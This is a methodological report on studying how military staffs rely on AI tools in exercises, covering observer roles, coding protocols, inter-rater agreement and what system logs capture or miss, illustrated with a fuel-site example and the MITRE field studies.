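# Observing how military staffs use AI in exercises: observers, system logs and after-action reports

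## What happens in a military exercise and what there is to observe

In a military exercise, forces prepare for war or another crisis by responding to an invented scenario. NATO (2023) distinguishes three forms. A live exercise involves troops, ships and aircraft. A command-post exercise involves only headquarters, meaning commanders, their staffs, and the communications within and between them. An exercise study can be a map exercise, a war game or a discussion group. The fighting units in a command-post exercise mostly exist inside a computer simulation, and the headquarters directs them as it would direct real ones. NATO's planning directive governs more than 900 exercises a year, according to the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre (2025).

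Staffs now use AI in these exercises, mainly language models that draft and summarise text, and software that picks out objects in imagery and helps to organise targeting. It is an open question whether staffs check the output, keep its errors or ignore it. To find out, observers have to watch a headquarters at work, and they need some knowledge of what a headquarters does.

### A staff at work

A staff is the group of officers and soldiers who plan, coordinate and write orders for a commander. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything a decision depends on. The work is therefore divided among sections, which each follow one subject, such as the enemy, the state of friendly units or supplies. Each section keeps a running estimate, an assessment of its subject that it updates as reports come in.

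US Army staffs plan by following a set sequence of steps called the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) explains it for junior leaders. The process begins when an order arrives from higher headquarters. The staff collects maps, the higher headquarters' plans and its own running estimates, and works out how much time it has. The commander sends subordinate units a warning order so that they can start preparing. The next stage is mission analysis, which the handbook divides into eighteen steps. The staff identifies the stated and implied tasks in the higher headquarters' order, studies the enemy, the ground and the weather, separates facts from assumptions, and proposes a mission statement. The commander does a separate analysis at the same time and can judge the staff's work against it.

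Next the staff develops several courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. It plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses and compares them on criteria it set beforehand. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes it up as an operation order. In a command-post exercise, the order goes to people who move the simulated units. Reports of the simulated fight come back to the headquarters, where part of the staff tracks the fight and adjusts to it while another part plans the next operation.

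The Center for Army Lessons Learned found in 2015 that, in practice, planning time is often extremely short, units often leave out steps, and errors from the early steps cause more trouble as planning goes on. Kuczynski (2023) wrote in the introduction to a newer handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, that the Army was still trying to reverse "negative" trends in planning at its training centres. Staffs skipped steps before they had language models, so an observer who sees a staff skip a step while using one should not assume that the model is the cause.

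### Who else is there

The US Army's warfighter exercises are a good example because their purpose is to train the staffs of divisions and corps, the Army's larger formations. The Mission Command Training Program can run up to five of these ten-day exercises a year, according to Blome (2025), in *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations*.

The staff being trained, which NATO calls the training audience, shares the exercise with several other groups. Exercise control, whose members are sometimes called the white cell, runs the scenario and keeps the storyline and key events on course. The Strategy Bridge recommends that they work like an opposing command post, with room for free play. An opposing force fights as the enemy, and when it is free to make its own decisions, no two battles run alike. *Light divisions train to fight armored units during warfighter exercise* (Howard,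 2022) reports that three infantry divisions fought a simulated battle against such an opponent in June 2022.

Observers watch the staff. In warfighter exercises these are observer coach/trainers, experienced officers from outside the unit, and senior mentors. They give the commander daily feedback, and the unit receives a detailed report at the end of the exercise, according to the U.S. Army (2016).

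People who build or adapt the software also have reason to attend exercises. In the 25th Infantry Division, comments from soldiers in the operations centre inform every software update, the division's innovation officer says in the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific*. Between two events in one series, the division and its technical staff joined four commercial products into a single digital workflow for artillery fire. The change made engineering sense, but such changes complicate research because the tool observers see at one event may not be quite the same as the one they saw at the last.

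### Where AI enters the work

US forces and NATO use the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines battlefield data on a shared map, uses AI to detect objects in imagery and video, and gives staffs a workflow for handling targets. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, after the conflict with Iran began (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

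Military staffs can use Maven in very different ways. In a 17-day warfighter exercise in early 2025, three contracting officers trained on it for about two days, then used it to follow contracted services and troop movements on the shared map. *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* (Williamson, 2025) describes their system as a simulation of Maven's AI, so the case is better evidence about the use of a shared map than about the use of machine judgement. In Warfighter Exercise 26-03, in March 2026, the Army's V Corps used Maven to build its picture of the battlefield faster. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) emphasizes the system's ability to flag enemy vehicles in surveillance video. An analyst who accepts such a flag is relying on machine judgement, which a contracting officer reading the map may not be doing. The corps's operations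 research officer warned that without careful definitions and data, such tools risk producing outputs that are "inconsistent or not actionable".

Language models reach staffs through other channels. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's portal for these models, GenAI.mil, added ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026 for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok was added alongside it and that Gemini was already available.

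Most published accounts of language models in exercises concern earlier models. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College using language models to wargame courses of action. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a capstone exercise there in the 2025 school year in which a language model played the higher headquarters, so the orders reaching the staff also came from AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a brigade at the Joint Readiness Training Center in April 2026 used language models for other work but not to develop courses of action, because it judged that they handle three-dimensional space badly. Such a decision is an important fact about how a staff uses AI, but it produces no log entries.

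Newer tools may also remove the need for a prompt. Richards and Arrington write that Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. If nobody has to ask a question, observers lose the clearest sign that someone is consulting the AI.

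### Reliance, trust and ground truth

Reliance is whether people use, change, check or reject an AI output, and trust is what they feel or say about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also separates the attitude from the observable behaviour and notes that the two can differ. For example, a captain with an order due in twenty minutes may have to paste in a draft from a model she distrusts. She would then report low trust on a questionnaire even though her order relied heavily on the model.

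Over-reliance is using an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or redoing one that is right. To identify either, an observer needs ground truth, an independent record of what was correct. Without it, the observer can still count how often a staff accepted the tool's output, but that count is easy to misread. If the tool is usually right, a staff that accepts everything will do well, and nobody will learn whether the staff can spot a bad output. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

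Exercises make some AI outputs easier to check than others. The simulation records every unit's position, so exercise control can check whether an enemy battalion was where the software put it. There is no comparable record of the correct plan. The score Richards and Arrington report from a two-week trial of AI-generated courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 measured viability, roughly whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. That is useful, but a viable plan can still lose the battle. Drafts are also hard to score, because a page of text is seldom wholly right or wholly wrong, and an officer may fix one sentence and keep a bad one beside it.

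### One paragraph from prompt to order

Suppose a logistics officer on a Marine division staff asks a language model to draft the paragraph on where a regiment will refuel before a river crossing. The officer pastes in last night's running estimate, but another section moved the fuel point to a different road this morning. The model's paragraph reads well but names the old site.

| Point | Check that could happen | Trace |
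| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer writes the prompt | Is this estimate current? | A log entry with the prompt and pasted text, if the tool keeps one; nothing on why the officer chose the old version |
| The draft appears | The officer compares the site with the shared map | A log entry for opening the map, a spoken remark to a neighbour, or nothing |
| The officer pastes the draft into the order | The officer corrects or rewrites it | A changed document; if the text stays the same, nothing |
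| The section chief reviews it | The chief asks where the site came from | A spoken remark, a comment in the file, or a nod |
| The staff compares the order's parts with one another | The movement plan names a different road | A changed document, probably with no note that AI wrote the faulty text |
| The staff compares the order with those of other headquarters | The regiment's own plan uses the new site | A message between headquarters, then a changed document |
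| The commander signs | The commander reads the paragraph | A signature; nothing on what the commander read |
| The regiment acts in the simulation | Trucks arrive at an empty site | A simulation record and some unhappy reports, with no link back to the prompt |

The two comparisons before signature are standard Marine Corps practice, called orders reconciliation and orders crosswalk. The crosswalk compares the order with those of higher, adjacent and subordinate commanders, as Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk* explains. But according to the university's *7-41 Signature*, commanders commonly sign before the staff has found and fixed the discrepancies, and they need not sign every annex or appendix. If the fuel paragraph is in an annex, it can go out without the commander's signature.

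The third row is hard to observe because an officer who reads the draft closely and changes nothing hands on the same text as an officer who never reads it. Someone standing behind the desk might see the difference, but it doesn't appear in the document. A log can also make the staff look careless by showing an unedited paste when a sergeant two tables away has already called out that the fuel point moved. System logs are a good record of what the machine produced, but they capture only some of what people thought about it.

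### Why study exercises, and what they are for

Most experiments on how people rely on AI come from settings unlike a military headquarters. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the tasks came mostly from education, ordinary business and leisure. In an exercise, professionals work in teams, and one person may rely on a paragraph that another passed on without reading. They also face deadlines and fatigue. Army planners are supposed to assess the staff's "level of rest or stress" before they begin, in the words of the Center for Army Lessons Learned. An officer may make a check out of habit on the first morning but skip it by the eighth night, and a one-hour laboratory task will not show that change.

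Researchers have little control over the conditions of an exercise. The enemy improvises, units arrive with different training, and nobody can run the same ten days again without the AI. The staff also knows that its mistakes won't kill anyone and that a wrong fuel point will lose only simulated trucks. That could make people careless, or being observed could make them more careful than they would be in war. Researchers cannot tell which from an exercise alone.

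The purpose of the event also matters. A training exercise is meant to improve the staff, who use the software as equipment. In an experimental exercise, participants try something new in order to learn from it. At an Air Force capstone event in 2025, for example, operators tried out ways to produce new courses of action quickly when conditions changed, and used Maven in a targeting scenario (DefenseScoop, 2025). A test is held to find out whether a headquarters, procedure or system meets a standard. A demonstration shows allies and adversaries what a force can do, and NATO lists deterrence among the reasons it holds exercises.

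Real exercises mix these purposes. According to Blanco, Warfighter Exercise 26-03 trained V Corps, supported a deterrence initiative on NATO's eastern flank, received distinguished visitors in Poland and informed the Army's next command-and-control system. *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026), which presents the fiscal year 2025 observations of the programme that runs the warfighter exercises, devotes its first chapter to experimentation. Sponsors, the commands that pay for an exercise and set its aims, may care about only one of these purposes, and that affects what anyone writes down.

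NATO's directive *Collective Training and Exercise* (2023) provides for four kinds of feedback, two of them mandatory. A trainer team must follow the staff's progress, and the staff and exercise control must each assess their own organisation. An evaluation team can also gather findings on a unit's readiness, which commanders use to certify it, and another team can examine capabilities across headquarters. An exercise can apparently meet its obligations without anyone studying how the staff used a particular AI tool, so that use can easily go unrecorded. Preparation can take up to 24 months, and the directive tells planners to refuse new training requirements that would put an exercise at risk once it is under way. A researcher who wants an exercise to include a question about language models therefore has to raise it early, probably before anyone knows which model the staff will use.

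## Observers in the command post

Most large exercises already have people watching the staff, even if no researcher got a question into the plan. They watch for different reasons, which shape what they write down. The logistics officer's paragraph that named the old fuel site is a useful test of what each observer would notice.

### Who watches, and for what

Observer coach/trainers usually have the best view. The U.S. Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), the regulation for its training centres, requires 24-hour coverage of key leaders, the command group, the command posts and the staff's functional cells. In a warfighter exercise, observers may have to cover up to 13 training audiences at once. They must also have current digital command systems, so in principle they can open the same map as the staff.

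Observers assess the unit against Army doctrine and coach it. An observer would probably notice if the fuel plan and the movement plan named different roads, and might raise it with the section chief that evening. Whether a language model wrote the text matters little for that job. At two of the centres where brigades train in the field, the regulation requires reviews to be "focused on performance and not process", and process includes checking a draft.

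These observers are also not fully independent of the exercise. Their own organisation develops the scenario and plays the headquarters above the unit. When an exercise needs more observers than the training programme has posts for, the unit's higher headquarters supplies the extra ones. An officer lent by a corps to watch one of its own divisions may know that division's habits well, but may also have to work with it the following month. Observers do receive training for the job. *Army's JMRC creates world-class observer, coach/trainers* (Mackall, 2026) describes a January 2026 course in Germany that recertified observers in monitoring units, collecting data and giving timely feedback.

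Test data collectors have a narrower job. They follow a collection plan written before the event to determine whether a system or procedure meets a requirement. A collector might time the logistics section from prompt to finished paragraph and note any software fault, but would record the wrong fuel site only if the plan covered factual errors.

Outside researchers study questions that apply beyond the unit, such as how often staffs check AI drafts. Because they don't have to coach the staff or certify anything, they can follow a draft from desk to desk. But they depend on their hosts for access, and they often know less than the staff about the work, such as what makes a good fuel plan.

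Engineers attend exercises to make the software work. The Army Research Laboratory's planning tool COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, was part of the Army experiment Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in July, according to Soldier Systems Daily. An engineer beside a logistics officer could discover that the tool had access to a newer estimate but failed to retrieve it, which nobody else in the tent would know. But the engineer would naturally look for faults that a software update can fix, and might give less thought to why a section chief approved the resulting paragraph with little scrutiny.

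### From an observer's notebook to a published finding

The Mission Command Training Program, which runs the warfighter exercises, has the most trained observers of any organisation discussed here. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) explains how their notes became a handbook. Experienced officers from the programme's four operations groups and an Air Force detachment recorded, analysed and refined observations. The handbook's main authors led that work and co-wrote the sections on their own subjects, such as intelligence or fires. The programme then arranged the material to follow the stages of an operation.

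In the fiscal year 2024 edition, each entry has an observation, a discussion and a recommendation. The intelligence chapter drew on "dozens of individual observations". The masthead lists the training programme as author and Blome as analyst, along with an editor and people responsible for security and public affairs. Six officers put their names to the fiscal year 2025 edition, which covered five exercises (Mower and colleagues).

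This is a sensible way to find problems that many headquarters share. An officer who has watched several corps staffs can tell one staff's confusion from a general weakness, and colleagues in the other groups can challenge that judgement. But refinement removes information that a study of reliance would need. Dozens of notes become one sentence about what units "often" do, and a reader cannot tell how many staffs had the chance to make the mistake and avoided it.

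In older research on joint exercises, Feeney, Salter and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Measurement Operations Controller (JMOC)*, found that observers using pencil and paper had trouble organising their notes and matching them to the training requirements. It was also hard to reconstruct what was happening in the exercise when a note was made. Analysts then had to "scrub" the notes, which meant finding, filtering and reviewing them for use in different reports. An analyst would have little reason to keep a note such as "staff used AI summary, no issues", although it could be the only record of an unchecked output.

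### Open notes: the wrong airstrip

Open field notes let the observer record whatever turns out to matter. A good military example, from many years before language models, is *Using Ethnography for Understanding Team Decision-Making in a Time-Sensitive Military Setting* (Drury, 2005). It describes two hours in a tent at a joint exercise, as part of research by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Five people in the tent had to use a drone's live video to assess whether bombers had hit some buildings beside an airstrip. The drone's crew sat in a separate shelter about 30 feet away.

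Security rules barred recorders and computers, so the notes were handwritten, unclassified and typed up each evening. Drury looked for signs of emotion and doubt, the influence of rank, the clues people used to judge information, and their reasons for using chat, telephoning or talking in person. The published transcript gives the time of each event and keeps Drury's interpretation in a separate column, so readers who disagree with the interpretation can still use the evidence.

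Drury used two methods of analysis. The first, information ecology, treats people, their practices and their technology in one place as an interdependent system. Drury used it to identify who depended on whom and whose role the others could not do without. That role belonged to the leaders, the most effective of whom was a lieutenant. The second, situated breakdown analysis, focuses on moments when events stop matching what people expect, because people then have to improvise, which reveals their reasoning.

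The main breakdown began at 15:28, when a master sergeant noticed that the video showed no ridge behind the airstrip. He compared it with the paper map on the tent wall and concluded that the drone was filming the wrong place. A staff sergeant radioed the crew, which was commanded by a major, and was told they were too busy to listen. The lieutenant walked over and told them in person. At 15:37 the crew still thought the ridge was missing from the video because the drone was directly above it. At 15:41 they turned the camera and found the right airstrip, four minutes before the people in the tent first saw a bomb.

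Drury concluded that rank had made it harder to get an urgent message through, that people under time pressure lost track of information, and that a crew that had already settled on a picture of the situation interpreted new evidence to fit it. The choice of channel also mattered. The lieutenant had more success face to face than the sergeant had by radio, and later used a secure telephone for a procedural complaint because it was too complicated for chat and chat was too public.

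This episode is relevant to AI because the crew defended a plausible picture supplied by a machine, while a man with a paper map checked it. A record of the camera's movements would have shown the sudden turn at 15:41 but not the 13 minutes of doubt before it.

Two hours in one tent is still a very small sample, and Drury acknowledges that breakdown analysis depends on luck. The MITRE team had spent about a week at this exercise and many weeks at similar ones, and it made recommendations only after comparing several events.

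A more serious limitation for the study of AI is that looking for surprise will tend to miss over-reliance, because nobody is surprised when staff accept a fluent but wrong paragraph. The logistics section would have looked calm and competent until the trucks reached an empty site.

### Fixed checklists

With a checklist, observers also record the cases where nothing notable happens. They count the same events on every shift, so they can calculate rates and compare their answers with each other. But someone has to decide beforehand what matters. If the form has no box for the colonel's habit of asking where a number came from, observers may not record it, even if it is the reason the staff checks anything.

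Feeney and colleagues prototyped a structured electronic form for observers, with a list of things to watch for on one side of the screen and prompts for observations on the other. They also considered electronic paper and handwriting recognition, but these were not reliable enough and would have added to everyone's workload. After interviewing the intended observers, they concluded that barriers to adoption would limit the tool's benefits for them, and took it to a different group. An observer who is also coaching a staff through a simulated attack does not have time for a form that takes two minutes per event.

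Observers can also take notes first and apply categories later. Hutchins and Kendall coded transcripts and chat logs from several real problem-solving events against written definitions of mental processes (*Analysis of Team Communications to Understand Cognitive Processes used during Team Collaboration*). Coding afterwards leaves time to argue about difficult cases, but the coder can use only what somebody wrote down or said.

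A short checklist with a line for remarks is probably the better choice for observing AI use in a headquarters. Observers can test it against open-ended notes from an earlier exercise or the first day, because those notes show which events are worth counting.

### A protocol for one question

A research team with two observers at a ten-day command-post exercise needs a question narrow enough to answer, such as "When AI output enters a staff product, how often does someone check it before the product leaves the section?" If the question were "How does the staff use AI?", the observers would fill notebooks without any rule about when to write.

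Next they define the event to be recorded. AI output enters a staff product when someone copies, retypes or attaches it to a document, slide, map layer or message that others will use. The logistics officer's pasted paragraph counts, and so does an analyst's decision to accept a vehicle that Maven has flagged in surveillance video, the use Blanco describes at V Corps. The definition does not require a prompt, so it also covers tools that offer options unasked. The team should also record each time someone consults an output and drops it, because otherwise the data would omit every case of under-reliance.

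Here, an output counts as "checked" if the observer sees or hears someone compare it with another source or ask a colleague whether it is right. With this definition, the coding sheet can fit on a card.

| Field | What the observer enters |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Start and end of the episode |
| Place | Cell, shift and role, without a name |
| Tool | Name and version, if visible |
| Output | Draft, summary, flagged object or course of action |
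| Product | File or message it went into |
| Check | Compared with a source; asked a colleague; none seen; view blocked |
| Result | Used unchanged, edited or dropped |
| Prompted by | The staff, a coach, an engineer or nobody |
| Remark | One line of open text |

Observers have to record "none seen" and "view blocked" separately, because an observer who watched an officer paste a draft straight into the order knows more than one who had someone standing in the way.

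If AI is in use in four cells, with two shifts a day for ten days, there are 80 cell-shifts to observe. Two observers who each work one shift a day can cover 20 of them, or 16 if they observe four shifts together to test whether they agree. They should choose shifts at random within the early, middle and late days, so that the sample includes tired staff at three in the morning as well as the hours when visitors are present. Many episodes will come from the same few officers, so 100 episodes will provide less information than 100 unrelated cases would.

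Observers should take all time stamps from a single clock and note on the sheet whether that clock shows real time or the simulation's time. In the MITRE study, the sergeant calling out the countdown was a minute or two off and nobody corrected him. Chat messages took up to nine minutes to travel between the tent and another command centre. Without a common clock and a note of the delay, an analyst could easily conclude that a staff had ignored a message it had not yet received.

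At shift change, the observer spends five minutes asking one or two people about particular episodes. *Team Decision Making in Complex, Time-Sensitive Environments* (Boiney, 2004), a companion study from MITRE, gives good examples of questions, such as "Why did you need to double-check that particular source?" For this protocol, the observer should also pick episodes with no visible check and ask neutrally how the paragraph came to be in the order, because "Did you check it?" invites people to say yes.

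These conversations can also expose false confidence. The lieutenant in Drury's tent was sure the bombs had destroyed at least three buildings, but when asked later which ones, could identify only two.

Finally, the team uses the time and file name to match each episode with the drafts, the signed order and any chat messages. The team needs these records to follow the fuel paragraph across several desks, because the observer sits at only one. Boiney rated observation as usually very good at capturing different channels of communication and social cues, but poor at following a whole exchange, because one person cannot be everywhere. Chat logs had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Interviews were best at explaining what people had been thinking, but they came late and were the least objective.

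Some hosts will not allow ten days. Drury (2008), in *A "Thin-Slicing" Approach to Understanding Cognitive Challenges in Real-Time Command and Control*, had three days in a control centre for military unmanned vehicles to study a task that would normally take weeks or months to understand. Drury used Applied Cognitive Task Analysis to structure the visit. A team with so little time should probably try to learn how people check in that headquarters rather than estimate how often they do.

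### Do two observers see the same thing?

Two observers should code the same episodes without conferring before anyone relies on the counts. In an invented example, both observers code the same 100 episodes, all of which they could see clearly. They agree that 40 were checked and 30 were unchecked. They disagree on the other 30: the first observer codes 15 of them as checked and the second codes the remaining 15 as checked.

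| | Observer B: checked | Observer B: unchecked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer A: checked | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Observer A: unchecked | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two observers agree 70% of the time, but they would also agree quite often if they assigned codes at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Each observer used "checked" for 55% of episodes and "unchecked" for 45%. By chance, both would use "checked" for 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of episodes, and "unchecked" for 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. Expected chance agreement is the sum, 50.5%.

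Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that the observers could have gained over chance:

(0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two observers had a kappa of about 0.39. That counts as "fair" under one widely used rule of thumb, which seems generous for a result that might be used to set policy.

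Two observers can report the same total and still disagree about many of the individual episodes. Here both would report that the staff checked 55% of AI outputs, but they agree on 40 checked episodes, and at least one of them saw a check in 70. The staff therefore checked between 40% and 70% of the outputs, depending on who is right about the disputed cases.

Unreliable coding also makes real changes look smaller. If the two observers make mistakes independently, and equally often in both directions, the table is consistent with each being right about 82% of the time. At that error rate, a real fall of 20 percentage points in checking between the first night and the eighth would appear as a fall of about 13 points.

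The observers should look for a pattern in the 30 disputed episodes. Perhaps one counts a glance at the shared map as a check and the other doesn't. They can then tighten the definition and code a new set of episodes. If they instead discussed the old episodes until they agreed and reported 100% agreement, that figure would not show whether they can apply the definition consistently.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement if the staff rarely checks. For example, two observers who agree on 5 checked and 85 unchecked episodes, and split the other 10 evenly, have 90% agreement but a kappa of only 0.44. It is therefore better to publish the whole table. Kappa also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so two observers who both miss every silent check will still agree very well.

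### What observers miss, and what they change

Silent checking is the hardest problem, and training observers better will not solve it, because an officer can read a draft closely and approve it without showing any sign of having checked it. The number of visible checks is therefore a minimum, and officers may have checked the draft in some episodes marked "none seen". The shift-change interview helps, but it depends on officers' memory and candour.

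A stronger remedy is for exercise control to plant a known error, such as an out-of-date fuel site, in the material the AI will draw on, and then track it. A reader who catches the error will normally correct it or raise it, which lets observers see a check that is otherwise silent. If the error reaches the signed order, any checking failed. Exercise control has to agree in advance and be able to withdraw the error before it ruins the training. The results are also weak evidence of whether staff would catch other kinds of error.

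People may behave differently because someone is watching. A logistics officer sitting next to a researcher might open the shared map just to be seen doing so, or might stop using a language model that the unit has not fully approved. Staffs in warfighter exercises are used to observers, which probably weakens the effect, but an observer who takes a note every time a chat window opens will soon reveal what the study is about. Observers can reduce the effect by arriving early, staying for days and taking notes on ordinary work as well.

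Drawing shifts by lot also lets the team measure the effect of being watched. If every cell's drafts are available afterwards, the team can compare how much people edited AI text on watched and unwatched shifts. More editing on the watched shifts would suggest that observation had changed people's behaviour, though with about 20 watched shifts the team could detect only a large difference.

Coaching is meant to change the behavior that observers are measuring. The Army's regulation treats short reviews with small groups of leaders during the exercise as a normal part of the event. If a coach asks on day three where a grid reference came from, and the section checks every grid reference on day four, the training has worked. But the ten-day average then mixes behavior from before and after the coaching, so it doesn't accurately describe the staff at either the start or the end of the exercise.

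In Drury's tent, the master sergeant who spotted the wrong airstrip was there as an assessor for the test and would not normally have been sitting with the team. A study that counted only caught errors would have credited the team without accounting for his help.

The simplest remedy is to have one person coach and another record. Where there aren't enough people, the analyst can use the "prompted by" field to separate checks the staff began from checks an outsider began, and a log of coaching sessions to compare behaviour before and after coaching. Coaches can also agree to withhold coaching on selected episodes until the order has gone out. This fits the regulation, under which the centres are to let the consequences of decisions develop fully so that cause and effect are visible.

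Developers who evaluate their own tool have an interest in a favourable result. Soldier Systems Daily quoted COA-GPT's programme manager as saying, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." That may describe the aim accurately, but the programme's manager is unlikely to be the first to notice if soldiers ignore the tool. The problem also arises outside AI. Feeney and colleagues reported positive feedback on the observers' software they had tested, and four of the five authors worked for Aptima, which made it.

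The software's builders should be included, because they can often tell a software fault from a user's error when nobody else can. They can explain individual episodes, but it is better for someone else to define the events, choose the shifts and do the counting, with the definitions fixed before the exercise starts. The builders should also avoid changing the software while the observers are measuring, or at least record each change.

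### How researchers get through the door

All of these remedies assume that a commander lets the researchers in. Researchers had such access at Comprehensive Shield, a staff exercise held at Kjevik Air Base in Norway from 20 to 30 April 2026. About 300 participants from the Swedish and Norwegian defence universities worked in a simulated NATO headquarters. The Swedish Defence University's *Military staff exercise provides unique research opportunities* describes how its researchers and their Norwegian colleagues studied how newly formed staffs become teams. The research that year was on teamwork, but the 2025 exercise had included an AI comparison.

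Before and during the exercise, the participants answered digital surveys about their backgrounds, their motivation and how cooperation developed from day to day. About half of the staff groups had a short team-building session on the first day, and the others served as a control group.

The arrangement was probably easy to accept for several reasons. The researchers worked for the institutions whose students were taking part, so they were not strangers. The armed forces wanted their question answered, because Sweden's entry into NATO means that its officers have to fit quickly into multinational headquarters. The surveys took little of the staff's time and did not require observers to stand beside them as they worked. Participants also immediately received personal reports comparing their answers with those of the majority of the headquarters, and they could use these reports in their coursework.

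A team studying AI could make a similar offer, for instance to show each section privately how its drafts changed between prompt and order. In return, it would have to ask for more than surveys, which would not show what the staff did with the drafts.

Publication would also lag behind changes in the software. The Swedish and Norwegian researchers planned to analyse their data in the autumn and submit an article before the end of the year, around eight months after the exercise. Journal review would then take more time. An AI study on that timetable would describe a tool that the staff had probably already replaced.

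### Engineers on the operations floor

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, had the opposite arrangement in 2026. When the war with Iran began in February, its leaders put data scientists and engineers beside the operators in its global operations centre for the first time. Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. Operators brought problems to the specialists, who had 24 hours to produce a first working version of an app, then revised it using feedback. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, all connected to Maven.

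Nobody had to negotiate access, and the work was real. The specialists could see what the operators saw on the floor's screens, and could find out the same day whether anyone used what they had built. One tool summarised State Department cables that might affect the command's routes and bases. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said four or five people had previously spent hours preparing that summary.

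This is weak evidence about reliance, though, because Samuelson is describing his own team's work and the figures are for apps built and time saved. An independent observer would have wanted to know what the commander did with the summary and whether anyone checked it against the movement records, which could have shown how many aircraft were actually late. The four or five people who used to compile the report by hand presumably noticed mistakes while doing so, and it would be useful to know who does that now.

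The arrangement would also have made measurement difficult, because the tools changed from day to day, the engineers responsible for them sat with the users, and no one could plant an error in a wartime operations centre to see who caught it. Exercises remain better for that kind of test, although they rely on simulation.

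## What system logs show and what they miss

Two observers at a ten-day exercise may see only a quarter of the shifts on which a staff uses AI. A system log, the software's automatic record of who did what and when, can cover every desk on every shift, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But developers usually design logs to help engineers find faults or security staff find intruders, and a log that does those jobs well may still omit information needed to study reliance.

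### What a useful log contains

A researcher needs at least these fields to follow the logistics officer's paragraph about the old fuel site from prompt to signed order. The times are invented.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry in the fuel example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User role | Whose job was this? | Logistics officer, night shift |
| Time | What happened first, and how long did each step take? | Draft appears at 02:10; officer copies it at 02:11 |
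| Prompt | What did the user ask for and supply? | A request for a refuelling paragraph, with last night's estimate pasted in |
| Model version | Which system produced this? | Name, version and settings |
| Sources retrieved | What did the tool look up for itself? | None |
| Output | What did the tool produce? | A paragraph naming the old site |
| Later edits | What did people change? | The officer shortens a sentence and keeps the site |
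| Approval or rejection | Who accepted it, or why did someone refuse it? | Section chief approves at 02:40 |

The model's version number is not enough to identify the system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen experts. They point out that a system's behaviour can change when its prompt templates, tools, operating rules or stored memory change, even if the model stays the same. If engineers improve a template on the fourth day and the staff rejects fewer drafts on the fifth, an analyst who has only the version number could conclude that the staff had become less careful.

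The record of sources helps separate the tool's mistakes from the user's. In the fuel example, the officer supplied an old estimate. If the tool had searched the staff's files and picked the old estimate itself, the paragraph would read the same, but the remedy would differ. For systems that choose their own inputs, Richard and colleagues recommend recording where each item came from, and when and by what path the system obtained it.

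The times recorded in a system log can rule out a careful reading but can't confirm one. Most people need more than a minute to read 300 words, so a chief who approves a draft of that length four seconds after opening it has not read it, at least not on that screen. A chief who takes ten minutes may have studied the draft or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

Analysts can easily misread edits if they measure only how much text changed. Correcting six characters in a grid reference may keep a regiment's fuel from going to the wrong place. An officer can also rewrite nearly a whole paragraph to suit a colonel's preferred style without noticing that it names the wrong site. It is better to compare the facts in the two versions, such as places, times and quantities, and to measure the amount of rewriting separately.

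Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues note that they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. They recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why. A short menu of reasons would be enough, such as "wrong", "out of date", "already had this" and "no time to check". Tired operators will tend to pick the first option, so the software should shuffle the order and perhaps ask about only one rejection in five.

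### Where the trail breaks

Even a log with all of these fields assumes that one person works in one program. Headquarters don't work like that.

If the logistics cell signs in once at the start of a shift and five people use the open window, the log shows a single, very busy user. An analyst can't tell whether the person who approved a paragraph also asked for it, and so whether a second person checked it. When a sergeant corrects an officer's draft, the log appears to show one user revising their own work. The analyst also can't see whether individuals become more or less careful over ten days. Separate sign-ins would solve this. Where the staff finds them too slow, observers can note who was at the keyboard, and analysts can match those notes to the log by time.

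Pasting text into or out of the tool loses information about its source. When the officer pastes the estimate into the prompt, the log keeps the words but not the file name or date, which would have shown that the estimate was old. The tool's log also doesn't record what happens to the draft once the officer pastes it into the order. The order's version history may show that a paragraph was added all at once, but not that it came from the tool.

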